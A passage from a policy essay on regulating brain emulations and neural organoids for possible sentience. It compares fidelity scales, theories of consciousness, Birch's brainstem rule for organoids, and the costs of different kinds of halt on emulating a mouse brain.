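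The equations do not specify what *x* should contain. It could be a short list of active regions or the position of every molecule, and a model could count as an emulation at one level of description but not at the next. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels. The examples in the table are models from earlier sections, placed by the kind of neuron they use.

| Level | What the model tracks | Example |
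|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in functional terms, as in classic AI | |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as modules, connected in the pattern typical of the species | |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | simZFish |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | Shiu's fly |
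| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a cell | BAAIWorm, Fugaku mouse cortex |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | |
| 8–9. Protein complexes | The state of protein complexes, then their location in the cell | |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules | |
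| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | |

Models near the top of the table need little computing power but a deep understanding of what each part of the brain does, while those near the bottom need far more computing power and less understanding. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought that emulating a human brain would require something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. All of these estimates concern the level of detail an emulation needs to work, which may differ from the level it needs to feel anything.

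Everyone in the field assumes that brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*, meaning that below some level, extra detail makes no difference to what the brain does. A programmer can ignore the electric currents in a computer because the logic operations don't depend on their fine detail. Turbulent water has no scale separation, so nobody can predict the large eddies without simulating the small ones. If brains are like turbulence at every scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

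A law could adopt that level as its cut-off, which would be less arbitrary than a percentage, but nobody knows what it is. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the 2025 report, lists which structures are essential among the unknowns that an emulation of a fly or small fish would help to settle, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A strict rule would block this work, which could help lawmakers decide where to set the cut-off. A cut-off found this way would be based on behaviour and brain activity, and feeling might still depend on finer detail.

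Sandberg and Bostrom measure success on a separate scale. Its lowest steps are only data: a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them. After that come:

- a *functional* emulation (criterion 3), which produces basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness
- a *species-generic* emulation (criterion 4), which shows the species' full range of behaviour and learning
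- an *individual* emulation (criterion 5), which resembles one particular brain more than any other, so that someone familiar with the animal could recognise it
- emulations that fill a social role, have conscious experiences or continue a particular person's identity (criteria 6a to 6c)

A rule against artificial sentience concerns criterion 6b, conscious experience, which Sandberg and Bostrom set aside as poorly understood and hard to test. They say it isn't obvious how the criteria relate to one another, so a model may have experiences before it meets the lower-numbered criteria. A mouse model that only slept and woke might already feel pain without resembling any particular mouse, so a law that applied only once a model met criterion 5, which requires that resemblance, could come far too late.

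### Seven dimensions and a minimum

A model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another, which a single list of levels can't show. Zanichelli and colleagues use seven separate scales. The connectivity scale, for example, runs from random connections through statistical rules to a verified connectome, and the plasticity scale runs from a fixed network to one that grows and prunes its own connections.

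In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues set minimum requirements for five of the seven features in a "minimal brain emulation". They require approximately all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a diversity of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and timing fine enough to capture spikes. They don't mention plasticity or neuromodulation, so an emulated mouse could meet this standard without being able to learn anything or having any working equivalent of dopamine.

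That minimum makes more sense for its actual purpose, which is to separate emulations from simulations. It is a strange minimum for a rule about sentience, since much of the evidence for pain in animals concerns learning and changes in motivation. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, requires much more of what he calls a "biologically faithful" emulation: neurons with many compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators with feedback, non-neural cells and a virtual body. Schons thinks no existing model should count as fully accurate.

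The paper and the website also define "whole brain" differently. The paper requires 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Shiu's fly model has about 91% of the neurons, so it meets the paper's definition but falls roughly 4,900 neurons short of the website's. Any law that used the term would have to specify which definition applies.

The condition on volume is the more useful part. Zanichelli and colleagues put about 16 billion of the human brain's neurons in the cortex, 69 billion in the cerebellum and fewer than 1 billion everywhere else. A human model could leave out the midbrain, the thalamus and the rest of the brainstem and still contain about 99% of the neurons. On Barron and Klein's theory, it would lack the structures that support basic experience. Those structures take up more space than their neuron count suggests, so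 a test based on volume would be more likely to detect their absence.

Some researchers would judge fidelity by how a model behaves rather than by which biological details it includes. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define it as how closely the model's behaviour matches that of the original individual, or of a typical brain, across a wide set of tests. They expect developers to balance accuracy and cost differently, and they want ethical standards to include a minimum set of tests. Their employer, the Carboncopies Foundation, also stresses internal activity, and argues that the right level of detail depends on what the emulation is for. For example, a model built to predict a drug's effects can leave out details that a copy of somebody's mind would need.

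It is sensible for engineers to ask whether a model is faithful enough for its purpose, but a regulator can't rely on that standard. A company that wants to test painkillers doesn't need to preserve a mouse's memories, so it could call a model without them faithful enough. The model would still have the mouse's capacity for pain, because the company needs that for its tests.

The Carboncopies Foundation is working on an ethics framework for whole brain emulation. In March 2026, Eon Systems said it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, which it expected to share in the "medium-term future". As of early December, Eon does not appear to have published the framework.

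### Grading four models

The table applies the seven dimensions to three existing models and to an imaginary mouse built with every feature on the list.

| Dimension | Minimal emulation | Shiu's fly | Eon's embodied fly | Fugaku mouse cortex | Imaginary whole mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Accurate connectome | Map of a real fly | Same map | Inferred from databases | Map of a real mouse |
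| Share of neurons | About all | 91% of the brain | Same | About 13% of the brain | All |
| Cell types | Diverse | Excitatory or inhibitory | Same, plus 64 types in a separate visual model | Diverse | Diverse |
| Plasticity | Not required | None | None | None | Full |
| Neuron model | Points or better | Points | Points | Hundreds of compartments | Many compartments |
| Neuromodulation | Not required | None | None | None | Several systems with feedback |
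| Time resolution | Spikes | Spikes | Spikes, with the body updated every 15 ms | Spikes | Spikes or finer |
| **Meets the minimum?** | | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

Both fly models fall short on cell types, and also on the share of neurons if the website's cut-off applies. The body in Eon's model doesn't affect the grades, because embodiment isn't one of the seven dimensions. The body would count towards Schons's stricter standard, though, and Birch's argument about behaviour applies only to models that have one.

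The Fugaku model is ahead of the fly models on neurons and cell types but behind them on wiring and coverage. Which is more faithful overall depends on how much weight each dimension gets. If a law used an average score, very accurate neurons could make up for connections that match no actual mouse. The minimal emulation avoids this by setting a threshold for every dimension, which is enough to make it a better legal model than a total score.

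The floors measure only whether an ingredient is present. A hobbyist could take the 11,691 neuron types in the male fly map, give each type its own randomly chosen settings, and claim that the model has diverse cell types, even though it would probably work less well than before. A regulator should therefore judge accuracy separately, as Zanichelli and colleagues do.

### What theories of consciousness imply

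Sandberg and Bostrom note that researchers could learn every part of the brain, and how the parts interact, without finding out how they produce consciousness. A laboratory might therefore build the imaginary mouse without knowing whether it felt anything. Whether it did would depend on which theory of consciousness is right, and the theories differ on whether the detail in a program matters at all.

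Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything that does the same job has the same state. Some of them think the relevant jobs are large-scale ones. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, such as memory and planning. A fairly coarse model, perhaps at level 2 or 3, could do that. If this is right and living mice are conscious, then the imaginary mouse is conscious too, but so is a much simpler one that has the same overall organisation and leaves out the ion channels.

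Other functionalists think the functions that matter happen at a finer level of detail, in the timing of individual spikes, the rhythms of large groups of cells or the chemistry of synapses. The imaginary mouse would still qualify on this view, but a less detailed emulation probably wouldn't, even if it behaved the same way.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues for functionalism at roughly the level of the neuron. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and they keep insisting that they see red and feel pain. Either their experience fades without their noticing, or it vanishes suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced, or it stays. Chalmers finds the first two options implausible and concludes that experience stays. The argument supports attributing experience to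 an emulation that reproduces each neuron's responses. It gives much less support for attributing experience to a coarse emulation, because a model of average activity doesn't replace neurons with equivalents.

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a system's physical parts influence one another as a unified whole, beyond what they do separately. Ordinary processors score very low whatever software they run. On this theory, the imaginary mouse would feel nothing on a rack of graphics chips, however detailed the program. It might feel something on hardware whose physical connections mirrored those of a mouse brain. Today's neuromorphic machines may not mirror a brain closely enough, since each core in Hala Point simulates thousands of neurons.

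Biological naturalists go further. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on how a living body regulates and sustains itself. On this view, a simulated mouse doesn't feel anything, at level 4 or level 10, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anybody wet. Seth replies to Chalmers that real neurons also have a metabolism to maintain, so a perfect replacement for one might have to be alive itself. A regulator who was sure of this view would stop worrying about software and concentrate on living brain tissue.

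Nobody should be sure of any of these views, and a regulator has to act before the argument ends. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one gives 30% to large-scale functionalism, 30% to the finer-grained kind, 20% to integrated information theory and 20% to biological naturalism. Suppose also that living mice are conscious and that each model does everything the relevant theory asks of it. The chance of consciousness is then:

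- coarse mouse on ordinary chips: 30%
- detailed mouse on ordinary chips: 30% + 30% = 60%
- detailed mouse on suitably brain-like hardware: 30% + 30% + 20% = 80%

The percentages are invented, and real models would fall short of what the theories require. But across a wide range of starting numbers, removing detail reduces the risk without eliminating it. Hardware can matter too, although none of the fidelity scales includes it. Anyone who puts most of their confidence in Seth's view will get low figures throughout, but they would need to be very confident in it to get below what Birch would call a realistic possibility.

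### Combining species and fidelity

Fidelity works best alongside another test. Suppose a law required a licence for any model that copied a vertebrate's brain and met the standard for a minimal brain emulation. It would not cover simZFish, the Fugaku cortex, or the huge random networks that a rule based on neuron count would cover. No existing model seems to meet both conditions. The first to do so would probably be a model of a larval zebrafish, some time after the animal's wiring map is finished. The law would still wrongly exempt a perfect emulation of a fly, as any rule limited to vertebrates would, and lawmakers would have to add flies to the list of covered animals to fix this.

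One objection is that developers would stop just short of the cut-off. Under the paper's definition, a company could avoid the rules by leaving out 11% of a mouse's neurons, or about 7.7 million. As with a limit on neuron numbers, it could make all the cuts in the cerebellum and leave the cortex and midbrain complete. It could also remove the diversity of cell types by giving every neuron the same settings. Shiu's fly model has identical neurons and can still predict a good deal.

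One reply is that developers want their models to work, and an emulated mouse with large pieces missing is less useful to them. This is true of wiring and probably of learning, but not of the missing bit of cerebellum, whose absence would hardly affect a study of pain.

It's also not always bad if developers stay below the cut-off. If the cut-off depended on a feature that matters for feeling, a company that left that feature out to avoid the licence would be doing what the law was meant to achieve. Avoidance is a problem only where the cut-off doesn't match the capacity for feeling, and a mismatch is likely to develop over time. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to include more detail than later ones, because the first developers won't know what they can safely remove. A cut-off based on those early models would cover them but not later emulations that worked just as well with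 less detail.

So the floors should be low, and they should refer to specific parts of the brain as well as percentages. A rule could depend on whether the model includes the midbrain, the cortex and the pathways that carry pain signals, and it could let the regulator disregard trivial omissions. Tax authorities have long had similar powers over arrangements that exist only to avoid tax. Developers would complain about the uncertainty, with some justification, but a company unsure whether the rule applied could ask for a ruling before it built anything.

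A deeper objection is that a low-fidelity model might suffer anyway. Mineault reports a popular form of this worry, unease over virtual flies, and large-scale functionalism gives it a respectable basis. Some enthusiasts have unintentionally strengthened it. Andregg, for example, took the performance of Eon's fly as a sign that the wiring holds much of the information and the neuron model relatively little. If so, leaving out the ion channels does little to rule out suffering.

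The best reply for current models is that they lack much more than fine detail. Even large-scale functionalists have little reason to attribute feeling to a network that has no needs and cannot learn. This reply weakens as developers add needs and learning, which they can do with simple point neurons. Another reply is that the objection applies well beyond brain emulation. If coarse organisation is enough for feeling, an AI system that copies no animal could also feel, and a law about emulated vertebrates would not cover it.

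Neither reply justifies treating everything below the cut-off as safe. Crude copies might even fare worse than good ones. A developer might leave out the system that dampens pain under stress in adult fish, and perhaps in larvae, to save effort or avoid needing a licence, and an emulated fish without it could be in more pain than a real one. The law should therefore require a review of any model of an animal's brain, at any level of fidelity, that combines learning with something like a punishment signal. The reviewer should ask what the developer left out and whether any of it would have made the animal's life easier.

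## Neural organoids: graded limits on living brain tissue

Birch has already drafted a rule that depends on particular parts of the brain, though he wrote it for living tissue. Neural organoids are small clusters of human brain cells that researchers grow from stem cells, mostly to study disease and early development. Some people worry that more complex organoids could one day feel pain, and several groups have been working out which organoids should require extra review.

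### What researchers have grown

Laboratories make neural organoids by supplying stem cells, often reprogrammed from a donor's skin or blood, with nutrients and growth factors. The cells then organise themselves into tissue resembling part of a developing brain. Most organoids resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception, according to *Neural organoids*, a 2026 report by the British Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

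A typical organoid is about the size of a lentil. It has no blood supply, so the cells at its centre starve once it grows beyond a few millimetres. Even so, some organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee and far more than a fruit fly, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026).

The best-known experiment in this area, DishBrain (2022), used a flat layer of neurons rather than an organoid. Kagan's team grew the neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. With electrical feedback, the neurons got better at returning the ball. The team called this "sentience", meaning that the neurons responded to stimuli through adaptive internal processes. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, advises against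 using the word this way because it means something different in animal ethics and law.

In a later experiment that did use organoids, a robot scanned Braille letters and turned each one into a pattern of electrical pulses. A machine-learning program then identified the letters from the organoids' responses. It was right about 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with several. This shows that the organoids responded differently to different letters, but only the program identified them.

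Grafting organoids into animals goes further, because the animal's body supplies blood, senses and movement. In 2022 researchers put human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The grafts connected to the rats' blood vessels and neurons, and activity in them could influence the rats' behaviour. At least one team has also put organoids into non-human primates.

Researchers also join organoids into *assembloids*. In one, stimulating the cortical part made a piece of muscle twitch. A four-part version from 2025 models the route that carries touch and pain signals through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex. The bioethicist Andrea Lavazza told Live Science (*Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*) that an assembloid with the right circuits could feasibly feel pain, even without pain-sensing neurons.

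Birch was more troubled by a 2019 study of plain cortical organoids. Trujillo's team kept them for ten months and recorded bursts of synchronised activity that became stronger and more frequent. The team had trained a statistical model to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain waves. The model could also estimate the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. Birch calls the result a "wake-up call", although the organoids were still far smaller and simpler than a baby's brain and the model could make its estimates from only some similarities between the two.

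### What triggers a review

Many universities, funders and journals rely on guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). The 2021 edition sorts research into work that scientists need only report, work that a specialist committee must review, and work that nobody should do. Organoids in a dish need only reporting, however complex they are. The reason, according to the guidelines as quoted by Live Science, is that there is "at this time" no biological evidence of consciousness or pain perception that would justify specialist review.

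ISSCR (2025) revised only the guidelines' rules for models of human embryos, leaving the organoid rules unchanged. The US National Academies published a broad assessment of organoids in 2021. But the Academies only advise, and they write such reports only when someone pays for them, so researchers can't count on an update.

In November 2025 a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers called in *Science* for a permanent international process to guide the field. The same month, scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. Some proposed comparing organoids with simple animals and watching for sustained brain rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that an organoid represents its own internal state. They also wanted compulsory ethical review to replace simple reporting once organoids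 reached thresholds based on some combination of size, complexity and function. The meeting didn't set any thresholds. One working group pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is going on.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics decided that a new law in Britain would be premature. Britain's Human Tissue Act doesn't cover material that laboratories create from human cells outside the body, so no regulator is clearly responsible for organoids. For now the Council wants best-practice guidance, better records and a shared framework for spotting possible sentience candidates, which could prompt compulsory extra review. By July 2026 early discussions about the guidance had begun, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

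| Source | What would trigger extra review of an organoid in a dish | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ISSCR guidelines | Nothing; researchers only report the work | None |
| US National Academies, 2021 | Nothing binding; the report is advisory | None |
| Asilomar meeting, 2025 | A combination still to be decided | Size, structure and behaviour |
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics | Signs of sentience candidacy, such as greater complexity, links to a body or computer, or an aim of reproducing pain | Structure, setting and purpose |
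| Birch | A working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles | Structure and activity |

Only the ISSCR guidelines are already in use, and they have no trigger for organoids in a dish.

Grafted organoids are different because animal research rules already protect the host. Review committees normally assume they know what a rat can feel, but human tissue might change that. Some Asilomar participants therefore wanted a broader review of certain grafts, covering whether the tissue could alter the animal's capacities and what behaviour should end the experiment. A committee would face the same problem if someone added extra cortex to an emulated rat.

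Another proposal bases the limit on fetal age. The philosophers Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu argue that organoids need no additional regulation until they resemble the brain of a 20-week-old fetus. Birch replies that the start of fetal sentience is very uncertain, with one cautious estimate as early as 12 weeks. Age is also a poor measure for an organoid, which can live for years without growing the parts that a fetus grows in months.

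### Birch's brainstem rule

The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, and its upper end is the midbrain. Under Birch's rule, an organoid of any size becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. An artificial device that did the same job would count too.

Birch's reasoning starts from brain death. Doctors may remove organs from a registered donor whose brainstem has permanently stopped working, no matter how much cortex remains. Birch lists five positions on sentience that policy should take seriously. They range from the view that sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to the view that it requires only the midbrain or something that works like it, such as the central complex in insects. All five imply that a person without any brainstem function feels nothing.

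This agreement explains why Birch doesn't consider present organoids to be sentience candidates, but a brainstem could be necessary for sentience without being sufficient. To argue that adding one could make an organoid sentient, Birch relies on Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms, whose theories locate basic feeling in or around the midbrain. These theories may be wrong, but Birch's rule requires only a realistic possibility of sentience, so an organoid with a brainstem would be a candidate. Birch leaves open that an organoid could qualify in another way.

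An organoid might acquire a brainstem by growing one. Cortical organoids have already grown the beginnings of eyes without anyone directing them to. An organoid might also connect to animal tissue. In 2019, organoids grew into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract. Birch imagines someone repeating this with a mouse's whole living brainstem.

Researchers are also moving towards the rule's threshold in more ordinary ways. They already grow midbrain organoids to study Parkinson's disease. A 2025 paper describes organoids that combine cerebral tissue, blood-vessel cells and tissue from the region that includes the brainstem. These organoids still lack complete blood vessels and long-range connections, and having brainstem cells is far from enough to regulate arousal.

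If someone did create a sentience candidate, Birch would consider two responses:

- *A targeted ban* would stop researchers from making that type of organoid, either for a fixed period or indefinitely. They could carry on with simpler brain organoids, and with kidney and gut organoids. Birch compares this to Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, which also gives up some knowledge for ethical reasons.
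- *A licence* would allow the work after a review of harms and benefits, as in animal research. Researchers would have to explain why an organoid without a brainstem wouldn't do.

Birch would ideally have the same boards review experiments on animals and organoids. Otherwise a board might reject an experiment on an organoid that could suffer, and the researchers might use mice instead, which almost certainly can.

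In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, McKeown (2023) argues against setting any point at which research must stop. Treatments for some brain disorders may depend on assembloids complex enough to suffer, and some studies may have to cause them stress. Nobody yet knows which conditions produce consciousness, so researchers can't reliably stay below the threshold. McKeown accepts the risk for the sake of human patients, and admits that the argument could be criticized as speciesist.

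McKeown's argument has some force against a ban, particularly when the research concerns a disease with no good treatment, but much less against a licence, which could still allow a stressful experiment if the likely benefit were large enough. Without a stopping point, researchers who found strong evidence of suffering would have no obligation even to reconsider.

### Applying the rule to emulated brains

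Birch wrote the brainstem rule for organoids, but it would be easy to apply to software. The rule would allow a model of the mouse's cortex alone, however many neurons it had. It would also allow the Fugaku model, which has 9 million neurons.

A larval zebrafish's whole brain has about a hundredth as many neurons as a mouse's cortex, which has 13.7 million by a figure Birch cites. A complete emulation of the fish's brain would still be a sentience candidate under the rule if it woke, slept and responded to a virtual body's needs. So would an emulation of only the parts of a mouse's brain below the cortex, if it did the same.

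The reference to artificial equivalents would matter more for software than for tissue. According to Birch, an equivalent of a brainstem would have to register the body's needs and rank them, coordinate responses, regulate arousal and support sleep-wake cycles. A timer that slows a network down every 12 hours wouldn't be enough. A complete fly emulation with a virtual body might do all this without anything shaped like a brainstem, but Shiu's fly model does none of it.

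Sleep-wake cycles are hard to use as a test for a program. Many brain models run for only a few simulated seconds, too short to show a cycle even if they contain everything needed to produce one. A developer could also remove the sleep system from an emulated mouse, leaving it permanently awake. The rule, read literally, would then no longer cover the mouse, even though it might be worse off than before. A law for emulations should therefore be based on whether a model contains a working arousal system, with sleep treated as evidence of one.

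### Could a cortex feel without a brainstem?

Theories that place consciousness in the cortex give the brainstem a smaller role. Birch compares the brainstem to a computer's power cable, which is needed to run a program but doesn't run it. An organoid without this support has no sleep-wake cycles and is unlikely to show the coordinated activity of a conscious cortex.

In software, a programmer can keep a network active without a brainstem, as the CerebroSim team already does with random background input. Random input doesn't regulate arousal, so it wouldn't count as an artificial brainstem. But if the cortex is what feels, and background input can keep an accurate copy of it in a waking state, the copy might have experiences and still pass Birch's test. The agreement about brain death can't rule this out, because it concerns living humans, whose cortex can't sustain coordinated activity after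 the brainstem fails.

The two families of theories would therefore rank emulations differently. Someone who thinks feeling begins in the midbrain should worry more about a complete emulated fish than about an emulated mouse cortex, while someone who thinks it requires a mammalian cortex should worry about the mouse cortex and hardly at all about the fish. Birch notices the same reversal with organoids, where cortex-centred theories give people more reason to worry about cortical tissue even though they often give reasons to doubt that fish feel.

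A regulator who takes both families seriously needs a second trigger, for models that reproduce most of a mammal's cortex and keep it in a waking state. This trigger should probably lead to a review rather than a ban. The Fugaku model would pass easily because its wiring is inferred and it cannot learn, but an accurate copy of a particular mouse's cortex would deserve a longer review. Birch does not claim that his rule identifies every sentience candidate, so it leaves room for this addition.

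### Slow tissue and fast copies

The work on organoids shows that people who disagree about consciousness can still draft a narrow rule before the system they fear exists, but not that institutions will adopt one. However, ISSCR has acted early on embryo models. Its 2025 revision bans researchers from using them for ectogenesis (development outside the womb), according to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models bans ectogenesis*. That ban may be easier to agree on because the outcome it forbids is easier to recognise than the moment when an organoid begins to feel.

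Regulators of organoids also have more time to act. Human brain tissue develops at roughly its natural pace even in a dish, and the brain waves Trujillo's team recorded took months to become more complex. Poor oxygen supply still limits growth. If an organoid showed worrying activity, its makers would probably have time to consult a committee before it changed much more.

An emulation could change much faster than an organoid. If one laboratory had a working model of a mouse's cortex and another had a model of its brainstem, someone might connect them as soon as the two programs could exchange signals. Laboratories could also repeat a mistake about one emulation in thousands of exact copies, whereas they struggle to grow even two organoids of the same size and structure. Review should therefore come before the first run of any model with a working arousal system, even if nobody has seen a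 worrying sign.

Structural triggers are easier to check in software. An inspector with access to an emulation could list its regions, trace the connections between them and see whether anything regulates arousal. Developers could also pause the emulation during the review, which nobody can do with living tissue.

Access is easier to control for organoid research than for brain emulation because organoid researchers need living cells. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants British tissue banks to refuse overseas requests that fall short of British legal or ethical standards, but brain modellers can download the fly's wiring diagram without anyone's permission. Control over access to living tissue is weakening, however. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to neural cultures for about $1,000 a month and doesn't require customers to disclose what they plan to do with them.

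## The mouse: what a halt there would cost

Almost every rule described so far would stop a complete mouse emulation or require a licence for it. The mouse is a vertebrate, a copy of its brainstem would meet Birch's test for organoids, and hardly anyone doubts that mice feel pain. The loss from a halt depends on how soon anyone could build such an emulation and on which part of the work the halt covers.

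### The map so far

In 2016 the American government began MICrONS, a $100 million project to scan a cubic millimetre of mouse brain (Zimmer 2025, *The New York Times*). Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse's visual cortex over six days. They then mapped the same tissue, using software to trace about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Much of that tracing is still unchecked, and by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

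Teams led by Harvard and the Allen Institute are working on volumes of up to ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. Both projects began under an NIH programme of 11 grants worth $150 million over five years, according to NINDS, one of NIH's institutes. The Harvard project seems to have lost NIH support in 2025 but to be continuing. The Allen team is using two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

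Most of the cost of mapping a complete mouse brain would be for human proofreading. In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, with the whole job taking up to 17 years, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Wellcome put the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. Proofreading the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*.

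Proofreading has since become much cheaper, at least in theory. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER was trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognize realistic shapes, so it can reject implausible joins by itself. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held across the whole brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion would fall to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

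E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method gives each neuron its own combination of up to 18 proteins, which work like a barcode. Technicians swell the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the details, and software uses the barcodes to match up broken pieces of the same cell. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, E11 Bio expects to deliver a map of the whole mouse brain with collaborators in five years for $100 million. The published demonstration covers about 0.01 cubic millimetres, or one fifty-thousandth of the brain, so this forecast assumes a good deal that has not yet been demonstrated.

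Images of the whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte, which is a million terabytes. Existing compression software can shrink such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. That would leave about eight petabytes, which is expensive but realistic to store.

| Source of the estimate | Goal | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome (2023) | Map | $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone | Up to 17 years |
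| E11 Bio | Map | $100 million | 5 years |
| Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute | Map | Not given | 10 to 15 years |
| Schons | Convincing emulation | About $1 billion, possibly ten times more | The 2030s, possibly ten years later |
| Eon Systems | Emulation | Not given | 2 years, from March 2026 |

The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives the estimate of ten to fifteen years, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports Eon's target. Eon's date is very hard to believe, because no laboratory had mapped a whole mouse brain by early December 2026, and the NIH programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of one by 2028. Eon could still announce a "mouse" on time by inferring the connections statistically, as the Fugaku team did, but the result would lack the accurate connectome that even a minimal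 brain emulation requires.

### Why the mouse is a turning point

Even with a perfect map, modellers would struggle to record activity throughout the mouse's brain, which they can do in the fish. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons near the surface, or 1.4% of the brain's 70 million. Electrodes reach deeper but pick up far fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record every neuron at useful speeds, with the speculative exception of "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered through the brain.

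Modellers will have to predict from their structure what most of the mouse's neurons do, using rules learned in smaller animals and in the MICrONS cube. If the method fails in the mouse, it will almost certainly fail in humans, whose brains are over a thousand times larger.

The Blue Brain Project, an effort to model rodent cortex, shows why a wiring diagram matters. Its researchers built a model of 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex without one. They placed realistic neuron shapes in a virtual block of tissue, connected cells wherever their branches came close, and then pruned the connections to match measured densities. The model reproduced several laboratory results. But as with the networks fitted to human brain scans, a good match doesn't show that the model works the way real cortex does. An accurate wiring diagram would rule out most of the wrong models.

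A finished mouse emulation would also be harder to check than a fish emulation. The best available test might use data from the International Brain Laboratory, which recorded from 267 brain areas in 115 mice trained to turn a wheel in response to a striped pattern on a screen. An emulated mouse with a virtual body could try the same task while its makers compared its activity with the recordings, area by area. This would catch a badly wrong model but could miss subtler errors, because the recordings would come from different mice from the one whose brain was mapped.

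### Three places to stop

"A halt at the mouse" could mean at least three things. A *mapping halt* would forbid making a complete connectome. A *running halt* would allow the map but forbid running any model of the whole brain. A *waking halt* would forbid only models that are awake and connected to a body.

| Work | Mapping halt | Running halt | Waking halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping a whole mouse brain | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
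| Modelling one region, such as the visual cortex | Allowed, with less data | Allowed | Allowed |
| Running a whole-brain model under simulated anaesthesia | Impossible without a map | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Running a virtual mouse that explores, learns and avoids harm | Impossible without a map | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Slices of preserved brain can't feel anything, so the best argument for halting mapping is that nobody could withdraw a mouse map once it was public, just as nobody can withdraw the fly's.

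A map alone can't run as an emulation, as the usual reply points out, and four decades of trouble emulating the worm support this. That reply will weaken if researchers learn to predict what a neuron does from its structure, because anyone with the public map and the published prediction rules will then have most of what they need to emulate a mouse. A legislature could allow mapping today and still want to control access to the finished data later.

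A halt on running emulations has a clearer purpose, because it stops the step at which suffering could begin. Modellers would still have plenty of work. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of a patch of mouse visual cortex produced predictions about wiring, and other laboratories later confirmed some of them. Another team trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. It can predict how individual neurons respond to new films without copying the brain's wiring, so even a strict ban on emulation should not cover it.

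Under a waking halt, researchers could run the whole brain as long as it stayed in a state like anaesthesia or deep, dreamless sleep. The Blue Brain team has already run its simulated piece of cortex with some settings that matched awake rats and others that matched anaesthetised ones. Modellers could test many of their rules about how structure determines activity by comparing an anaesthetised emulation with recordings from anaesthetised mice.

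Researchers couldn't study learning, fear or addiction in an anaesthetised emulation, and nobody can be certain that a simulated anaesthetic removes experience. The halt should apply to any model that is awake or dreaming, whether or not it has a body. If it applied only to models that were both awake and embodied, a laboratory could comply by keeping an emulated mouse awake without a body.

### What medicine and science would lose

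The most certain loss would be the chance to test whether the rules learned in flies, fish and pieces of cortex still work when a mammal's cortex, midbrain and cerebellum all act on one another. Nobody will know until someone emulates a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a successful mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in human emulation. A halt would therefore also delay human emulation, which some of its supporters would count as a benefit.

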